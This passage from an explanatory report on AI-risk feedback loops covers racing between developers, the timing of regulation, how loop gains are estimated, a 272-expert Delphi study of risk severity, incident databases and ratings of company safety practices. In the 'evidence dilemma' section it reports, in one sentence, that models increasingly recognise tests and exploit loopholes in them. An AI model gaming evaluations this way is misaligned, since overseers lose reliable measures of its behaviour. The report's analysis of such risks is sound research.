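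But voters reacted to costs they could see. Rising electricity bills reach every household, whereas a gradual loss of variety in what people believe is harder to notice. Hashim also judges that AI did not decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. Companies can build elsewhere, and Revell (2026) reported in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expected strong spending on AI in 2027.

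The election may have a larger effect through new laws. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it disrupted Republican plans to override state AI rules. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump could veto it, though Hashim thinks the election result makes him more likely to sign. Such a law would bind every developer, unlike the industry's pacing proposals and the White House Accord, which are voluntary.

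Courts offer another balancing loop, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take more care. Hashim suggests that Congress might consider strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had not been careless. This would weaken one of the causes of racing, because a developer would bear more of the harm from its own accidents. However, a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the collapse of a society. A lawsuit also needs someone who can prove an injury, which nobody in particular could do if culture became less varied.

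### Are the balancing loops fast enough?

Social media sets a discouraging precedent. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's argument that Congress never passed meaningful rules for the platforms after the debate that began in 2016, so regulating them fell mainly to judges and juries. Newton adds that AI is developing much faster.

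If METR's trend continues, the length of the tasks that AI can complete will grow about a hundredfold between one congressional election and the next. Even if Congress passed a law by the end of March 2027, less than five months after the 2026 election, AI could by then complete tasks about two and a half times as long as it could at the election. Officials would still need time to implement the law.

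In the example of two linked loops, a law that cut each loop's own gain by 0.2 would lower the pair's gain from 1.1 to 0.9, so the harm would begin to shrink. But if the law took effect only after 24 rounds, the harm would already have grown almost tenfold. A late law can still work if the damage is reversible and the people who want the law have kept enough power to pass it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues formally that as AI stops depending on people, people gain less and less from trading with it, until they gain nothing. Their position is then secure only if laws still hold after they have lost their bargaining power. As a practical response, *Token Taxes* urges governments to pass taxes on AI while they still depend on their citizens enough to want to.

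## How the loops are measured

Whether a loop runs away depends on its gain, but estimating the gain just by watching the loop run can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose two developers, A and B, ignore each other completely. Chips become cheaper, and each speeds up its work by 20 per cent. Later, chip prices rise a little, and each slows down by 5 per cent. Plotting A's changes of pace against B's gives a straight line with a slope of 1, as though A matched every change B made, when the true reaction slope is 0. Swapping the two developers also gives a slope of 1. The naive estimate of the loop gain is therefore 1, the threshold of a runaway, even though there is no loop.

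Controlling for chip prices would correct this example. But developers also respond to the same investors, customers, published research and alarming news, and nobody can list all the influences they share. Timing is also unreliable evidence of who is influencing whom, because if the cheaper chips reach B a month before A, A will appear to follow B.

When the developers do react to each other, the comparison can be wrong even without a common cause. Suppose both true slopes are 0.5, and unrelated events of similar size, such as a failed training run or a large new contract, keep changing each developer's pace. The naive comparison then gives a slope of 0.8 in each direction, because B's pace already includes B's reactions to A. The estimated loop gain is 0.64 instead of 0.25.

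Researchers can avoid both errors by studying an event that directly affects only one developer. If a fire at B's data centre leaves B 10 per cent slower and A then slows by 3 per cent, A's reaction slope is 0.3. This works only if the fire doesn't affect A in some other way, for example by sending B's customers to A. Estimating B's slope requires an event that directly affects only A. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment if they did not cause it.

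The usual tools for studying cause and effect are poorly suited to loops. Trilling points out that the standard causal diagrams, called directed acyclic graphs, forbid any chain of arrows that returns to its starting point. Researchers can get around this by spreading the loop out in time, so that A's pace in January affects B's in February, which affects A's in March. But that takes many measurements close together, and even large surveys usually question the same people only a few times. Trilling therefore recommends following fewer people and measuring them far more often.

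### Four grades of evidence

There is no agreed scale for evidence about feedback loops, but it helps to separate four grades:

1. **One link measured.** A study shows, for example, that flattery makes users surer of themselves, but not that their certainty leads to more flattery.
2. **The whole loop closed in a simulation or laboratory.** The output goes back in as input for several rounds, under conditions that the researchers chose.
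3. **The loop observed in the field through a natural experiment.** Something changes one link in real use, and researchers follow the effect back to where it started.
4. **The gain estimated.** Field data give a number, with a margin of error narrow enough to show whether the loop settles.

The last grade is hard to meet. If the gain is 0.8, plus or minus 0.1, the loop multiplies a disturbance by somewhere between 3.3 and 10. If the margin is 0.3, the loop might settle quickly or might never settle.

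| Mechanism | One link | Whole loop in a simulation or laboratory | Loop in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Fernández Domingos and Han | Armstrong and colleagues; Gan; Fudenberg and Koh | – |
| Organisational failure | Repenning and Sterman; Barkett and colleagues | – | – |
| Epistemic degradation | Glickman and Sharot; Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues; Conlon and Schwardmann; Velez and colleagues | Shumailov and colleagues; Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues (simulations) | Qiu and colleagues (WildChat), in part |
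| Runaway optimisation | Han and colleagues; Milli and colleagues; Gauthier and colleagues | Ensign and colleagues; Williams and colleagues | Nie and colleagues, in part |
| Runaway optimisation in AI research | METR | Forethought | – |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Players in the race experiment could react to each other for many rounds, but the analysis isolates only one reaction. The WildChat and Meta studies count only partly as field evidence, because the WildChat team could not observe the models' training and too much else was changing at Meta. The five-second trading pause in the 2010 flash crash is a better natural experiment than either, but it involved much simpler programs.

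The table has no column for the fourth grade because none of the studies in the table qualify. Estimates of *r*, the return on AI research, come closest, but they range from well below 1 to well above it and are based on the work of human researchers.

A higher grade doesn't always mean better evidence. Researchers choose how strongly each part of a simulation reacts, so they largely choose the gain too, and a careful trial of one link may teach us more. Evidence about one link is also more useful for ruling out a loop than for establishing one. The gain of a simple loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so if one link is zero, the gain is zero. This is why the experiment on covert persuasion is valuable. If a chatbot's passing remarks hardly change anyone's mind, a loop that depends on those remarks can't run away, although one that works through open flattery still might.

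### What 272 experts believe

When gains have not been measured, researchers can ask experts instead. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then may revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study with three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

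The experts considered 24 risks from the subdomains of MIT's risk repository. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They divided the points once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

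Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity under business as usual, tied for the highest of the 24. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6. False information scored 3.44.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
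| Governance failure | 14% | 5–10% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Overreliance on AI | over 5% | 5–10% |

The figures of 14 per cent for governance failure and 7 per cent for false information come from the trade news site PPC Land. The ranges follow from Saeri and colleagues' findings that, with mitigations, every risk stayed at 5 per cent or more and only five, none of them in this table, stayed above 10 per cent. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

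None of the 24 risks matches organisational failure. "Governance failure" refers to regulation that can't keep up with AI, not to a company whose own safety routines wear down.

The severity score is a weighted average of the five levels, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, so very different forecasts can produce the same score. Dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons also scored 3.49, but with a forecast chance of catastrophe of at least 21 per cent. The average also treats the levels as evenly spaced, although "substantial" harm covers up to 99 deaths and "severe" harm up to a million.

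### Why these figures are not measurements

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. The experts they surveyed know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

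The design of the question also raises the estimates. MIT FutureTech lists ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, and experts who thought several were possible had to choose the most severe level that any of those harms reached. If a risk had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe of each kind, its overall chance of causing at least one would be 9.6 per cent.

The scale also has no category for financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts. One expert asked where to put a loss in that range. Experts who expected such a loss had to round it up or down, and rounding up raised the estimated chance of catastrophe.

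The drop from 16.6 to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics is the steepest in the table, but it does not measure the effect of a policy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have imagined a binding treaty and another a voluntary code. They also did not ask whether any particular measure would work.

The most serious limitation for measuring feedback loops is that the experts rated each risk separately. Suppose two risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are unrelated, the chance of both catastrophes happening is 1 per cent. If either would certainly set off the other, it is 10 per cent. The experts' ratings would be the same in both cases. Saeri and colleagues did not assess joint probabilities, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated.

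Rating risks separately can also mean counting the same disaster twice. If a hurried developer releases a model that criminals then use for a devastating cyberattack, the harm belongs under both competitive dynamics and cyberattacks. In written comments, some experts described links that they could not express in numbers. One called competitive dynamics "upstream to many of the risks" elsewhere on the list, and another described overreliance as self-reinforcing and very hard to reverse.

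The five-year limit also puts slow loops at a disadvantage. A loop that doubles a harm every four years would have little effect by 2030, even if the harm eventually became very large. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find sudden security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change, which may partly explain why overreliance ranked so low for severity.

An alternative is to estimate the steps that lead to a harm instead of the harm as a whole. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow such a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. They complain that current AI assessments often make no serious attempt to cover the possible pathways to harm. Writing down the steps would at least show where two risks have a step in common, but for a loop, assessors would also have to estimate how much of the harm feeds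 back into the first step.

### Incident databases

Databases of AI incidents record events rather than opinions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that sorts incidents by type of risk, severity, number of people affected and alleged developer. These records can show that a kind of harm has happened, and their dates can help researchers check whether a company tightened its precautions after an incident.

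Incident databases are much less useful for measuring growth. Slides from the MIT AI Risk Repository, based on the separate AI Incident Database, show AI incidents growing rapidly but include a warning that most go unreported. If the share of incidents that people report rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the count doubles without any change in the number of incidents. Reporting may also form its own feedback loop, as patrols do in predictive policing, if journalists look hardest where they have already found a story.

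The databases also don't record total use, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of incidents. If incidents rise from 100 to 200 while use grows fourfold, the rate has halved. Companies do have such totals; Anthropic, for example, knew how many transcripts it had searched for unauthorised access. Even a perfectly accurate rate would leave out harms that don't occur as incidents, such as a slow loss of variety in what people believe.

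### Ratings of company safety practices

Several organisations publish ratings of AI companies' safety practices. Written policies are the easiest part for outsiders to grade. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). These frameworks describe how companies plan to manage risks, and most of the commitments are voluntary.

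A rating based on stated policy would almost inevitably miss organisational failure, because routines can weaken while the policy stays the same. Suppose a company's framework requires a long list of checks, and with each release staff skip a tenth of the checks they did last time. After seven cuts they would be doing fewer than half of the original checks, but the framework would deserve the same grade. A company that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes what it finds might also look worse than one that never investigated.

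Ratings are also proxies, so if customers or investors began to rely on them, a company's easiest response would often be to write a better document. Records of conduct, such as how long a company took to act on a warning, are harder to embellish, but outsiders can seldom see them unless the company gives them access, as Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR after the incidents of 2026.

### The evidence dilemma

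Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI develops faster than evidence about its risks emerges. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted crimes such as fraud and blackmail are. They also warn that testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

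Even the report's own evidence was soon out of date. In February 2026 it said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, though this looser measure requires them to succeed only half the time.

Feedback loops make the dilemma worse, because a runaway loop and a harmless one look alike at first. After three trips around the loop, a disturbance of 1 has grown to a total of 4.6 if the gain is 1.1, and 3.4 if the gain is 0.9. With patchy data, nobody could confidently tell the two apart. After ten trips the totals are 18.5 and 6.9, and the difference is obvious, but by then much of the harm has happened.

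### What would let a gain be estimated

In principle, researchers can measure a loop before the harm grows by making a small, harmless change and measuring how much of it feeds back. A small effect is easily lost among other changes, so researchers need to repeat the test many times or keep a comparison group that the change does not reach.

**Competitive dynamics.** In the laboratory, the first step is to repeat the race experiment with a computer rival that moves at random. In the field, OpenAI's decision to delay training in September 2026 resembles the data centre fire, because it followed a failure of OpenAI's own security. If OpenAI fell six weeks behind its plans and a rival then added two weeks to its own schedule, the rival's reaction slope would be about a third. But the summer's incidents had alarmed the whole industry, so a rival might have slowed down anyway.

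Estimating a reaction slope to within 0.2 takes roughly 100 independent observations if a rival's random moves are about as large as everything else that affects a developer's pace. At four major releases a year, collecting that many would take 25 years. Weekly records of how each company divides its staff and computing power between safety and capability could supply 100 observations in two years. But companies don't rethink their plans every week, so these observations wouldn't all be independent, and the wait would be longer. Companies probably wouldn't publish these records, but they might give them to an auditor who reported only the estimated slopes.

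**Organisational failure.** A company could plant known faults in its own test systems and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 90 out of 100 in one quarter and 75 a year later, checking has weakened, even if the policy hasn't changed. To find out whether a clean record was the cause, the company could regularly remind some randomly chosen teams of their recent successes and others of their near misses, then compare how many faults each group catches.

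**Epistemic degradation.** The most obvious missing experiment would extend Glickman and Sharot's chain by retraining the network on the answers of the people it had biased, exposing a new group to it, and repeating this for several generations. A bias that grew from 3 points to 6 and then 12 would indicate a steady gain of 2, while one that grew from 3 to 6 and then 7 would be levelling off. A parallel chain without AI would show how much of the change came from practice alone.

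Studying real chatbots requires longer records. Trilling recommends data donation, in which people hand over the histories that companies already hold about them, often covering months or years. European law gives people the right to request this data. Researchers could combine donated chatbot histories with frequent short surveys of the donors' opinions to see whether beliefs shift after particular conversations. This would not show what entered the next model's training data, which only the developer knows.

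**Runaway optimisation.** A platform could keep a small random group of users on an old version of its system while everyone else received each new one. The new versions would explain any difference that developed between the two groups' tastes, but not changes that both groups shared. Meta could have used such a group to learn why its reward model went out of date within a month. Developers could study AI research similarly, by randomly assigning some teams more AI labour and others more computing power.

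Outsiders can measure a platform's half of a loop without the platform's help. They can use programs that pose as users, click in different patterns and record what the platform recommends, a method Trilling calls agent-based testing. One investigation that Trilling cites found that YouTube promoted extreme content in this kind of loop but that Reddit and Gab did not. Researchers can then measure the human half and multiply the two to get the loop's gain. Suppose that ten extra clicks on angry videos lead a site to recommend 20 more of them, and that people click on a fifth of those. The ten extra clicks lead to four more, so the gain is 0.4.

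This piecemeal method may be the only one available for loops that run through a whole society, because there is no second society to use as a comparison group. It will miss any path that nobody thought to measure. In the video example, video makers may also respond to the extra clicks by making angrier videos, which would make the true gain higher than 0.4.
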